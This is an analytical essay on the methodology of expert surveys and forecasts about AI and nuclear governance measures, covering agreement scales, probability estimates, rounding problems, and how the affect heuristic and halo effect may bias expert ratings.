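Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of their statements raised agreement, and they describe the high agreement as "a feature, not a bug". They wanted to find practices with broad support, which companies and standards bodies could then work out in detail. Vague statements are useful for that purpose. A committee about to draft a standard on audits would learn more from a survey showing that almost no specialist objects to the idea than from one in which half the panel rejected a particular audit procedure.

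The wording also made many of the statements hard to reject. The statement that labs should establish "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models averaged 1.80, but people who think current restrictions are too strict can agree with it as easily as people who think they are too loose. More specific restrictions scored lower. Releasing a model in stages averaged 1.33, not releasing powerful models openly unless a lab can show that doing so is sufficiently safe averaged 1.25, and considering access only through a controlled online interface averaged 1.19.

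The statements on risk assessment followed the same pattern. The general statement that labs should assess risks before deploying a model ranked first, with an average of 1.90. A statement that labs should repeat the assessment after a significant update averaged 1.14, and one that applied it to models used only inside the company averaged 0.97. The last two would require additional work in specific circumstances, so respondents could more easily think of cases where the work would be wasted. They would also require labs to treat updates like new models and internal uses like external ones, so wording may not fully explain the lower scores.

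Schuett and colleagues instead attribute the lower ratings of particular deployment strategies to those statements being too general, because the right strategy depends on the situation. The two explanations can both be correct, since people tend to agree with a goal that lacks details if they can fill in acceptable ones, and to doubt a rule stated without exceptions if they can think of one. The statements also gave no dates, so some respondents may have judged what labs should do immediately, and others what labs should do when AGI is close.

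The defence is weaker when the results are used to set priorities. Schuett and colleagues suggest that American regulators and legislators could use their findings "to prioritize different policy interventions". The data support a rough ordering that puts the least popular practices last, but not a choice among the most popular ones, where the wording was often most general and the averages are hardest to tell apart. Nobody asked respondents whether they would still want outside audits if each one delayed a release by three months, and an official would need to know that before putting audits ahead of a less burdensome measure.

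Two years later, an outside reviewer raised related concerns in *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), published by The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. The evaluator found the paper insightful and relevant to policy, but warned that safety-minded people might be overrepresented and that it is hard to infer from abstract agreement what would happen in implementation.

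The first concern fits how Schuett and colleagues recruited. They acknowledge that their list of invitees probably leaned towards people they knew, and that it favoured specialists with a record in AGI safety and governance over, for example, safety engineers from aviation. While the survey was open, they also held a workshop for the same invitees on how to create and implement safety and governance practices, and reminded the 21 who attended to fill in the survey. Some respondents may therefore have answered after an hour of discussing the subject with colleagues. The survey had no comparison group of experts from outside the field, so nobody knows how far a shared inclination towards caution raised the averages.

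### Rating 27 measures and then choosing ten

Uuk and colleagues made two changes that should draw out more distinctions. They asked about four risks separately, so each expert was asked for 108 ratings, and then asked each expert to choose the ten measures that together would reduce the risks most effectively.

The share of experts who agreed that a measure would be effective varied across the four risks. The table gives the lowest and highest share for each of the eight measures that the researchers finally recommended.

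| Measure | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70% | 91% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62% | 87% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70% | 86% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63% | 83% |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 59% | 79% |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | 51% | 78% |
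| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% |

Agreement about filtering (monitoring for dangerous requests and answers) differs by 33 percentage points depending on the risk, but agreement about whistleblower protections differs by only nine. That makes sense because an employee can report almost any kind of danger, while a filter needs a recognisable target such as computer malware or the genetic sequence of a virus. Experts who ticked the same answer for every risk could not have produced these differences. The highest figures for the eight measures differ by only 16 points, and the lowest by 19. The experts seem to have distinguished between risks at least as clearly as between these measures, although the eight were selected for their popularity, so their figures are naturally similar.

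Experts drew similar distinctions in their written comments. Several thought unlearning, a set of techniques for removing a harmful capability from a trained model, might work against well-defined dangers such as knowledge of biological weapons. Many doubted it could do much about discrimination or damage to democracy, where no one can identify a single piece of knowledge to remove.

When choosing ten of the 27 measures, almost two-thirds of the 76 experts included third-party audits, compared with 37% for the average measure. The experts made 760 choices in total, or about 28 per measure, so this average would be the same even if everyone had chosen at random.

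Uuk and colleagues required a measure to appear in more than 40% of the experts' combinations before they would recommend it, and also required more than 50% agreement on its effectiveness. The 40% threshold is only three points above the average. If every expert had picked ten measures at random, the number choosing any one measure would have had a standard deviation of

√(76 × 0.37 × 0.63) ≈ 4.2 experts

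and each measure would have had a chance of about 29% of reaching the 31 choices it needed. About eight of the 27 would have passed, which happens to be the number of measures that the researchers recommended.

Around 50 experts picked third-party audits, roughly five standard deviations more than the average. Random choice would practically never produce this, so the experts were not choosing at random. But the survey gives no good reason to think that a measure that only just passed the threshold is better than the typical measure on the list. For a single measure, chance becomes an unlikely explanation when about 48% of experts pick it, and the figure should be higher for someone searching through 27 measures for the winners. The evidence of support for audits is therefore much stronger than the evidence for separating the eight recommended measures from the other nineteen.

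A ban on high-stakes uses of a model ranked higher in the combinations than in the separate ratings, while access for outside researchers ranked lower. Uuk and colleagues suggest that a ban might be more effective alongside other measures, and that some measures might add less once others are in place. For instance, an expert who has already selected audits could reasonably leave out researcher access, because both allow outsiders to find problems in a model. Uuk and colleagues also warn that the differences might reflect inconsistent answers, because the survey was complex. A single round of answers isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

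Experts also gave different kinds of reasons for their ten choices. Many favoured measures that were practical and open to outside scrutiny, which are properties of the measures themselves. Others said they preferred measures that would slow the arrival of powerful AI in society. That preference can raise the rating of any burdensome rule, whether or not it works as intended.

### Feasibility answers and bundled measures

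Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91% of experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. The format of the questionnaire explains much of this apparently extreme lack of differentiation. The questionnaire had no separate question about feasibility. "Not feasible" was an answer option in the question about effectiveness, and the researchers counted everyone who chose a different answer as accepting that the measure was feasible. An expert who never thought about feasibility, or who had doubts but still wanted to record a view on effectiveness, would have been counted as accepting it too.

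The comments were more critical. Only 8% of the panel had marked unlearning as not feasible, but the experts who discussed it in their comments considered it immature and worried that users could recover the removed capabilities. Several experts also doubted that anyone could forecast a model's dangerous capabilities before training it, which a risk assessment before development requires. Only 24 of the 76 experts commented on feasibility, so their views may not represent the panel's.

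Combining several measures into one item can hide distinctions that experts would otherwise make. Before the main survey, 15 people at a workshop during a Center for Human-Compatible AI conference rated an earlier list of 37 measures. Two of the five lowest-rated were ethics reviews and dual control, which requires at least two people to approve a critical decision. One participant wrote that recent events at OpenAI showed how ineffective ethics reviews can be, and another wrote that two badly vetted people could get around dual control.

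The main survey included both ideas in a larger item called "risk-focused governance structures", together with a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team. Depending on the risk, between 59% and 79% of the experts agreed that this combination would be effective, and it became one of the eight recommended measures. The two groups of raters were different, and the first was tiny, so the change may not be due to the bundling. But an expert who thought internal audits useful and ethics boards useless could give the bundle only one score, so an official reading that score cannot tell which parts the experts thought effective.

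### Comparing the two panels

Two panels independently ranking the same measures first is better evidence than high reliability within either panel. Third-party audits and risk assessment before deployment came near the top in both surveys, although the earlier survey asked what labs should do and the later one asked what would reduce risk. Incident reporting had the broadest support in the later survey and the tenth-highest average in the earlier one, where its gap from the leaders could be due to chance.

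The panels were not fully independent, however. Uuk and colleagues cite the earlier survey as a source for 15 of their 27 measures. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both papers, and Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the first, was a respondent in the second. At least three other people appear on both published lists of respondents, and many respondents to each survey stayed anonymous. The panels may agree partly because they drew on the same small professional community. The much larger survey by Saeri and colleagues cannot serve as a third check because it covered only packages of measures.

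The surveys diverge more on know-your-customer screening, which requires a company to check who its customers are before giving them access to a powerful model. Of the 38 people who answered that question in 2023, none disagreed that labs should do it. In 2024, 9% of experts marked it as not feasible, the highest share for any measure, and it scored relatively low on effectiveness and in the choice of ten. The two panels may have had different opinions, or the gap may come from the question changing from what labs should do to what would reduce risk.

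## Studies that ask for a change in probability for each policy

Researchers can ask experts how much each policy would change the probability of a disaster, rather than only whether they agree with it. Williams and colleagues ran the fullest study of this kind, on nuclear weapons, for the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024. The estimates show how large an effect experts expect from each policy, which an agreement scale cannot do, but they rank the policies in almost the same order as a yes-or-no question would have. For AI, researchers have collected such estimates only for a few safeguards and scenarios.

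### Six nuclear policies

The policy questions went to 109 experts and 39 superforecasters between June and August 2024. They estimated how each policy would change the probability of a nuclear catastrophe, meaning at least 10 million deaths before 2045. Everyone considered the same six general policies:

- a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states in a crisis
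- failsafe reviews, in which each of these states looks for ways that an accident or false alarm could lead it to use its weapons
- a joint framework for assessing AI in nuclear command systems, with a moratorium on high-risk uses, agreed by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council
- ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by all nuclear-armed states
- a treaty to stop producing material for nuclear weapons, signed by the same five countries, India and Pakistan
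- an end to the US president's power to order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval

Williams and colleagues told respondents to count only what a policy would cause. For an arms treaty between the United States and Russia, respondents had to count any reduction in risk from limiting weapons but ignore the improved relations that the signing would indicate. The same instruction would matter for AI. A country that passes a law on audits is probably already more careful about AI, so a forecaster who considers only "the risk if the law passes" may credit the law with that care.

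The table gives the median cut in risk, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets, and the share of respondents who expected any cut.

| Policy | Experts' median cut | Experts expecting a cut | Superforecasters' median cut | Superforecasters expecting a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% (10–51%) | 89% | 15% (5–29%) | 95% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% (6–39%) | 78% | 10% (2–25%) | 95% |
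| AI framework and moratorium | 20% (4–40%) | 78% | 7% (2–17%) | 86% |
| Test ban treaty | 10% (0–33%) | 61% | 5% (0–20%) | 68% |
| End to president's sole authority | 10% (0–25%) | 64% | 3% (0–17%) | 62% |
| Weapons material treaty | 9% (0–22%) | 58% | 3% (0–11%) | 65% |
| All six together | 50% (31–80%) | 93% | 42% (24–75%) | 100% |

The median expert expected the communications network to reduce the risk nearly three times as much as the treaty on weapons material would, and the median superforecaster expected it to reduce the risk five times as much. But in both groups, ranking the six policies by the share of respondents who expected any reduction gives the same order as ranking them by the median reduction, apart from ties. An official who wanted only a ranking could therefore have asked whether each policy would reduce the risk at all.

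The estimates are more useful for judging the size of a policy's effect. Equal shares of superforecasters expected the network and failsafe reviews to help, but the median reduction they estimated was 50% larger for the network. Among experts, failsafe reviews and the AI framework remained tied on both measures, although the median respondent spent nine hours on the whole survey.

Many respondents also said that a policy would do nothing. Among experts, 42% expected no effect from the treaty on weapons material and 39% expected none from the test ban. In Schuett and colleagues' survey about AGI labs' practices, only 4.5% of answers were disagreements. This gap may be due partly to the difference in subject and partly to the question. Someone who considers a practice harmless but useless can still agree that companies should adopt it, but would naturally answer "no change" to a probability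 question.

Respondents also did not simply give high numbers to familiar ideas. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, an abstract of a later article on the survey, notes that they attached relatively little importance to two widely discussed proposals: ending the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and promising never to use them first.

### Disagreement between respondents

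Asking for numbers did not make experts agree more closely about which policies are better. If the answers about each policy followed a bell curve, the published ranges would imply that differences between the six policies account for about 6% of the variation in experts' estimates and 8% in superforecasters'. The figure was about an eighth for the 50 practices in the survey by Schuett and colleagues. The comparison is rough because many answers in the nuclear study were exactly zero, which does not fit a bell curve. Williams and colleagues also chose the six policies partly for their potential to affect the risk, which probably excluded obviously ineffective ones.

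The rest of the variation could come from general optimism about policy, from particular views of single policies, or from noise. The published results provide some evidence about which. Williams and colleagues averaged each respondent's estimates for five of the policies, leaving out the one on the president's authority because many people thought it would increase the risk. The median expert's average estimate was a 25% reduction in risk, but the average of the five policies' medians in the table is 17%. For superforecasters, the figures are 18% and 8%.

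If respondents had differed only in general optimism, the same person would have given the median estimate for every policy, and the two figures would be equal. The figures can differ when different people favour different policies. In an extreme case, five experts each think that a different one of five policies would halve the risk and that the other four would do nothing. The median cut is then zero for every policy, but each expert's average cut is 10%. General optimism alone therefore cannot explain the nuclear estimates. Some of the variation must come from views about particular policies or from noise, and only repeated answers from the same people could separate the two.

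General optimism did vary, though, and experts with more years in the field expected less from the policies on average. Williams and colleagues found no clear link between these averages and people's views on how fragile nuclear deterrence is or how easily a nuclear war would escalate.

### All six policies together

If the network and failsafe reviews worked independently, together they would cut the risk by 40%. The median expert estimated that all six policies would cut it by 50%, which would require the other four to remove only a sixth of the remaining risk. But the medians for those four multiply to 0.59, so if they also worked independently, they would remove 41% of the remaining risk.

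The medians for different policies can come from different people, however, so multiplying them can mislead. Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.64, a cut of 36%, which is less than the 42% they expected from the whole package. On these figures the policies would seem to reinforce one another, the opposite of what the experts' medians suggest.

Each respondent's average allows a sounder test, because the product of several positive numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal. If an expert's five estimates leave 75% of the risk on average, their product cannot exceed 0.75⁵, or 0.24. At least half of the experts had an average of 0.75 or lower. By their estimates, the five policies together would cut the risk by at least 76% if they worked independently, before counting the change to the president's authority. The same calculation for superforecasters gives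 0.82⁵, or 0.37, a cut of at least 63%.

Both figures are far above the median estimates for the package, 50% and 42%. Many respondents therefore seem to have expected the policies to overlap, or to have given each policy more credit when considering it alone. Under either explanation, an official who combined the separate estimates as if they were independent would expect too much from the package. Of the experts, 3% thought that adopting all six policies would increase the risk, because so much change at once would be destabilising.

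### Preferences compared with estimated effects

Williams and colleagues also had respondents rank nine policies, made up of the six general ones and three about a particular rivalry, such as that between India and Pakistan. They ranked them once by how much they wanted governments to adopt each policy, and once by how much they wanted a non-profit organisation to receive 500 million US dollars to promote it. For the second ranking, they were supposed to consider the policy's effects, its chance of adoption and the difference that money would make. The table shows the experts' results, with 1 as the most favourable rank.

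| Policy | Median cut in risk | Average rank for adoption | Average rank for funding | Chance of adoption | Chance with funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 3.3 | 2.9 | 15% | 25% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 3.8 | 3.5 | 15% | 30% |
| AI framework and moratorium | 20% | 4.6 | 3.6 | 20% | 30% |
| Test ban treaty | 10% | 4.3 | 4.7 | 6.5% | 10% |
| End to president's sole authority | 10% | 6.7 | 6.3 | 10% | 20% |
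| Weapons material treaty | 9% | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5% | 6.5% |

Of these six policies, the communications network and failsafe reviews came first and second in both rankings. The network also had the largest estimated effect, and failsafe reviews tied with the AI framework for the second largest. Lower in the rankings, preferences did not match the estimates. Experts preferred the test ban to the AI framework, although they expected the ban to cut the risk by only half as much. Their median estimate of the cut was the same for the test ban and for ending the president's sole authority, but 41% put the test ban among their three favourites and only 13% included ending sole authority.

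Part of the reason is probably that 8% of experts thought the change would increase the risk, by slowing the American response in a crisis and making deterrence less credible. No expert thought the test ban would increase the risk. A median doesn't show such a minority. Preferences can also reflect effects unrelated to a catastrophe, such as a policy's cost or symbolic value.

The funding ranking should depend more on effectiveness. Multiplying each policy's extra chance of adoption by its median cut in risk gives a rough estimate of how much of the risk the money would remove. These estimates are 3% for failsafe reviews, 2.5% for the network, 2% for the AI framework, 1% for the president's authority, 0.35% for the test ban and about 0.14% for the treaty on weapons material. This fits the AI framework's move ahead of the test ban in the funding ranking. But experts still ranked the change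 to the president's authority last of the six, while the calculation would put it fourth. Either they gave heavy weight to the possibility of harm, or their general preferences influenced a ranking meant to be about results.

### Estimates about AI

The closest counterpart for AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. It is about whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, could help people make biological weapons. The Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

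The median expert's baseline was 0.3%. The Institute then described 13 things that LLMs might become able to do, and respondents gave a new probability for each. If an LLM matched the best of several expert teams on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the median rose to 1.5%. Some of the other capabilities raised the median by about the same amount. Similar numbers could mean that respondents failed to distinguish between the capabilities, but an LLM that has one may well have the others, in which case similar answers would be correct.

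For the questions on safeguards, respondents had to assume that AI had already enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus. In the 50% case, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. This estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. The drop is 68% in relative terms and removes about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline.

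This result is much more informative than "most experts agree that safeguards would help", but it applies to a combination of measures. The AI safeguards alone included two, since the Institute's scenario required companies both to keep their models' weights private and to prevent "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it without the company's controls. A legislator could not use the 0.4% to work out the effect of passing only the screening law or only a rule on weights.

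The experts' precise answers also rested on some poor guesses about AI. Most participants thought that no LLM would match the top virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. In a later test, described in the Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants predicted the results of a randomised trial of how LLMs affect people's skills in a biology laboratory. Superforecasters were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. When respondents saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an epidemic moved closer together, so at least some of their earlier disagreement came from missing information.

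Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran their workshop on AI policy in spring 2023, with about 20 participants. Only five or six people answered each question on average. The median of five or six answers is one person's answer or the average of two people's. Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning they could easily change.

One of its questions was about the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 under different policies for computer hardware. An organisation counted if its largest training run used at least a tenth of the computing power behind the first transformative AI system. The medians were 51% and 68%, a difference of 17 percentage points. Converting this difference into an effect on risk would also require estimates of the risk with many such organisations and with few. If the risk of catastrophe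 were 6% with many and 4% with few, a policy that lowered the chance of having many by 17 points would lower the risk by 0.17 × 2, or 0.34 percentage points. If having few organisations were more dangerous, because power would be more concentrated, the same policy would increase the risk.

No published study appears to have asked AI experts how much each of many governance measures would change the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues asked about an unspecified package of mitigations for each risk. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues came closer in one respect in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions about future events, then measured how much the answers would be expected to change a forecast of human extinction from AI. But an event can change a forecast without affecting the risk. News that a treaty had failed,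 for example, might raise a forecaster's estimate mainly because it showed how badly governments were cooperating.

The Institute also has a standing panel that could answer such questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that respondents gave separate estimates for slow and rapid progress in AI. In the slow case AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid case it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

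| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These medians do not measure the effect of a policy that slows AI down. Progress might be slow because the technology turns out to be difficult or because governments restrict it, and the risk could differ between the two cases. For example, a government ban could drive development into secret projects. The panel did forecast one governance measure directly, giving a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. This forecast does not cover how much risk the measure would remove.

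AI models may estimate the change in probability for each policy before human experts do. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several leading models forecast catastrophic risks. According to its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the accompanying white paper includes preliminary forecasts for different policy scenarios. Models do not get fatigued by long lists, but their forecasts also vary, with estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

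### Rounding at low probabilities

Rounding can hide differences between policies when probabilities are small, even if respondents answer carefully. From a baseline of 5%, a 20% cut in risk is one percentage point. An expert who answers in whole percentages will write 4% for any cut between 10% and 30%, so the communications network, failsafe reviews and the AI framework would all get the same answer. From the superforecasters' baseline of 1%, the answer would stay at 1% for each of the six policies and for the whole package, which would cut the risk by 42%, to 0.58%.

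If respondents can choose only answers spaced *h* percentage points apart and the baseline risk is *p* per cent, neighbouring answers differ by *h* / *p* of that risk. The table shows this gap for several baselines.

| Baseline | Whole percentages | One decimal place | Two decimal places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.3% | none possible | 33% | 3.3% |

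AI forecasts are often in the bottom row. The baseline in the biological risk study was 0.3% a year, and the Institute's panel also gave 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 when no speed of progress was specified. If audits cut a 0.3% risk by a fifth, it would fall to 0.24%. A respondent who rounds to one decimal place would write 0.2%, which looks like a cut of a third. A respondent who expects a cut of a tenth would write 0.3%, which looks like no effect. Rounding can therefore exaggerate differences between measures as well as hide them.

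Asking for more decimal places helps only if experts can judge probabilities that precisely. Williams and colleagues cite a 2018 study, led by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, of forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. Precise forecasts became less accurate when the researchers replaced them with broader ranges. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within six months. Nobody has yet been able to check whether experts can tell a 0.30% risk of catastrophe from a 0.24% one.

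Asking for the relative change avoids most of the rounding, since "a fifth less" is as easy to write when the starting probability is 0.3% as when it is 5%. It also removes a large source of disagreement. For the communications network, the middle half of experts' answers ranged from a 10% cut to a 51% cut, a fivefold difference. In percentage points, the middle half ranged from 0.02 to 4.4, a more than two-hundredfold difference, largely because experts disagreed widely about how likely a nuclear catastrophe was.

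Median absolute cuts can also make weak policies look weaker. A 9% cut from a 5% baseline would be 0.45 percentage points, but the experts' median absolute cut for the treaty on weapons material was 0.01 points. Because 42% of experts expected no effect, the median fell among the smallest cuts above zero, and many of those presumably came from experts who thought the baseline risk was tiny.

A relative change can't be calculated when the baseline is zero. Two experts put the baseline risk of nuclear catastrophe at zero, so Williams and colleagues had to leave them out of the relative-change figures. An official choosing between measures can usually work with relative changes, but one deciding whether any measure is worth its cost also needs the baseline.

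## How general attitudes and feelings shape ratings of separate measures

The affect heuristic, in which people answer a hard question from their general feeling about the subject, could shape how experts rate AI governance measures. Working out how much third-party audits would reduce the risk of a catastrophe is hard. An expert who favours regulation might instead recognise audits as AI regulation, react mildly favourably and answer "a lot" based on that reaction. The next measure is also regulation, so it would get the same reaction and much the same answer. An opponent of regulation would go through the same steps and answer "hardly at all" each time. Psychologists have tested the affect heuristic mainly on students judging technologies such as nuclear power.

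A belief that regulation generally works can also raise every rating without reducing the relative differences between measures. Suppose an expert thinks that three perfectly enforced measures would remove 10%, 20% and 40% of a risk. If the expert expects a real regulator to achieve half of that, the estimates become 5%, 10% and 20%, and the third measure is still four times as effective as the first. Now suppose the expert likes regulation and, from that feeling alone, would estimate a 30% cut for every measure. If that feeling counts for three-quarters of each estimate and the original figures for the rest, the estimates become 25%, 27.5% and 32.5%. The third measure now seems only 1.3 times as effective as the first, and all three might get the same rating on a five-point scale.

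People seem to combine impressions roughly in this way. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic and colleagues (2007) give the example of a possible roommate who is both intelligent and obnoxious. Earlier studies had found that a weighted average describes such combined judgements well, and that more precise impressions get more weight. "Obnoxious" should therefore count for more, because its meaning in a roommate is clearer than that of "intelligent". An expert probably has only a vague idea of how much audits would lower the chance of a catastrophe, so a clear feeling about regulation could easily outweigh it.

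Experts who reason from a belief that regulation works also respond to different information than experts who answer from a feeling about regulation. The first group should lower their estimate of how well audits prevent disasters if they learn that the regulator has no staff. The second group might lower it if they learn that audits are expensive, even though an expensive audit can prevent as many disasters as a cheap one.

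### A lecturer's manner and accent

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, tested whether an overall impression can change specific judgements even when people have enough information to make them independently. They filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian lecturer, who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. He was warm, enthusiastic and respectful of his students in one interview, and cold in the other, where he said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one version and rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

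On an eight-point scale, average liking was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The first group split about evenly on his accent, and the great majority of the second found it irritating.

The lecturer might have smiled more when he acted warm, and so looked better. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. This check could not rule out a difference in his accent, but the first students' different ratings of his appearance and mannerisms are hard to explain without a halo effect.

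The students were unaware of the influence. When researchers asked some of them whether liking the lecturer had affected their other ratings, most said no. Students who saw the cold version tended to say the reverse, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. If experts are no better at noticing such influences, asking them whether their general support for regulation affected their answers will not reveal much.

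### Perceived risks and benefits

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that people who judged an activity high in risk tended to judge it low in benefit, and that this was linked to their overall evaluation of the activity. In reality, risk and benefit should be either unrelated or positively related across existing activities, because risky activities with little benefit tend to be banned. The researchers concluded that people confuse risk with benefit.

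But the same pattern could come from careful thought. Someone asked about the risk of X-rays might subtract the benefits and report the net risk. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) describes two experiments designed to distinguish this explanation from the affect heuristic.

In the first study, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars, pesticides and alcohol. Half had about five seconds for each rating, and the others had no time limit. The theory was that people in a hurry have less opportunity to calculate and will rely more on feelings. Finucane and colleagues calculated, for each item, the correlation across participants between perceived risk and perceived benefit. It averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and was more negative under time pressure for 19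 of the 23 items. For alcohol, it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it.

The evidence is weaker when the correlations are calculated within each person's own ratings. They averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The time pressure was also mild, since the hurried students spent about 4.4 seconds on each risk rating and those with unlimited time spent only about 5.5. The experiment therefore provides little guidance about experts who spend several minutes on each governance measure.

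The second experiment gives stronger evidence about cause. American students (219 by the count used in the analysis, though the paper also gives 213) rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each student's texts described either the risks or the benefits as high or low, and did not discuss the other. For example, a text on the good safety record of nuclear power did not mention how much electricity it produces. Among students who read that text, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, as intended, but the average benefit rating also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02.

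Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, the average changes in the two ratings, measured relative to their standard errors, correlated at −0.75. Individual students were much less consistent. The texts produced the intended change in only half of the 657 cases. Within that half, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and stayed the same 31% of the time.

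In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people, half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. The correlations were −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. The table shows how much people changed their rating of the attribute the text did not discuss.

| What people read | Rating that the text did not discuss | Average change on a ten-point scale |
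|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

The affect heuristic correctly predicts the first three changes, but it also predicts that people who read about low benefits will see more risk, and they did not. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about risk may provoke stronger feelings than information about benefits. People may also know that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous, because nobody would tolerate one that was both.

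Neither team measured whether feelings caused the changes. Efendic and colleagues say that a cognitive explanation remains plausible, and that people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". The experiments do show that information about one attribute can change people's judgement of another. If AI experts react similarly, telling them that audits are cheap could raise their estimates of how much risk audits remove.

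### Toxicologists and financial analysts

Specialists know more about their subject than students do, so they might rely less on feelings. Slovic and colleagues describe two studies of British toxicologists that suggest specialists still rely on feelings to some extent. In the first, the toxicologists' judgements of risk and benefit were inversely related, as other people's are, and the strength of the relationship depended on how they felt about the items.

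In the second study, the toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemical items, including benzene, aspirin and second-hand smoke, on a scale from bad to good. They then judged the risk from a very small exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Slovic and colleagues reasoned that these risks should be uniformly low, leaving almost no variation to correlate with feelings. But 95 of the 97 toxicologists gave higher risks to the chemicals they felt worse about, with a median correlation of −0.50. Those with the strongest inverse relationship in the first study also tended to rely most on feelings in the second.

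The feelings may also have had a sound basis. A toxicologist may have negative feelings about benzene because it is dangerous, and may doubt that the regulator has set the level of concern correctly. It would then be reasonable to judge a small dose of benzene riskier than a small dose of aspirin. A correlation of −0.50 could also come from tiny differences between the risk ratings, since the toxicologists may have thought all the doses nearly harmless and still ranked them in an order that matched their feelings.

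Experts' attitudes vary with where they work. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996), a survey analysing 312 questionnaires from members of the British Toxicology Society, found that toxicologists in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than those in universities. Respondents also disagreed considerably about how toxic some chemicals were after reading the same summaries of animal studies. Attitudes may have contributed to this disagreement, but it could equally come from different views on how well animal studies predict harm to people.

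Financial analysts seem to rely on a general attitude mainly when they lack specific knowledge. In a 2001 study by Yoav Ganzach, which Slovic and colleagues cite, analysts expected both high returns and low risk from unfamiliar stocks that seemed good overall. For familiar stocks, they associated higher returns with higher risk, as financial theory does. Most AI governance measures probably resemble the unfamiliar stocks, since nobody has observed how well a licensing system or a limit on training runs prevents a catastrophe. General support may affect ratings less for measures with a longer record in other industries, such as incident reporting.

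### Insensitivity to scope

Ratings that come from a feeling about a cause may barely respond to how much a measure achieves. Researchers call this insensitivity to scope and know it best from surveys that ask what people would pay for public goods. In 1992, Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch reported that separate groups of Canadians offered similar average amounts for a broad package of environmental services and for just one item in it, disaster preparedness. They argued that people were paying for the moral satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which a small project can provide as well as a large one. Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade later argued that the amounts offered in such surveys express attitudes to an issue and are poor measures of economic value.

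Critics objected that Kahneman and Knetsch had described the goods too vaguely for people to know what they would get. People may also have good reasons to offer little extra for a larger good, since their budgets are limited and the first protected lake may be worth more to them than the tenth. The economist Richard Carson reviewed later studies and found that in most of them people offered more for larger goods. Scope insensitivity therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

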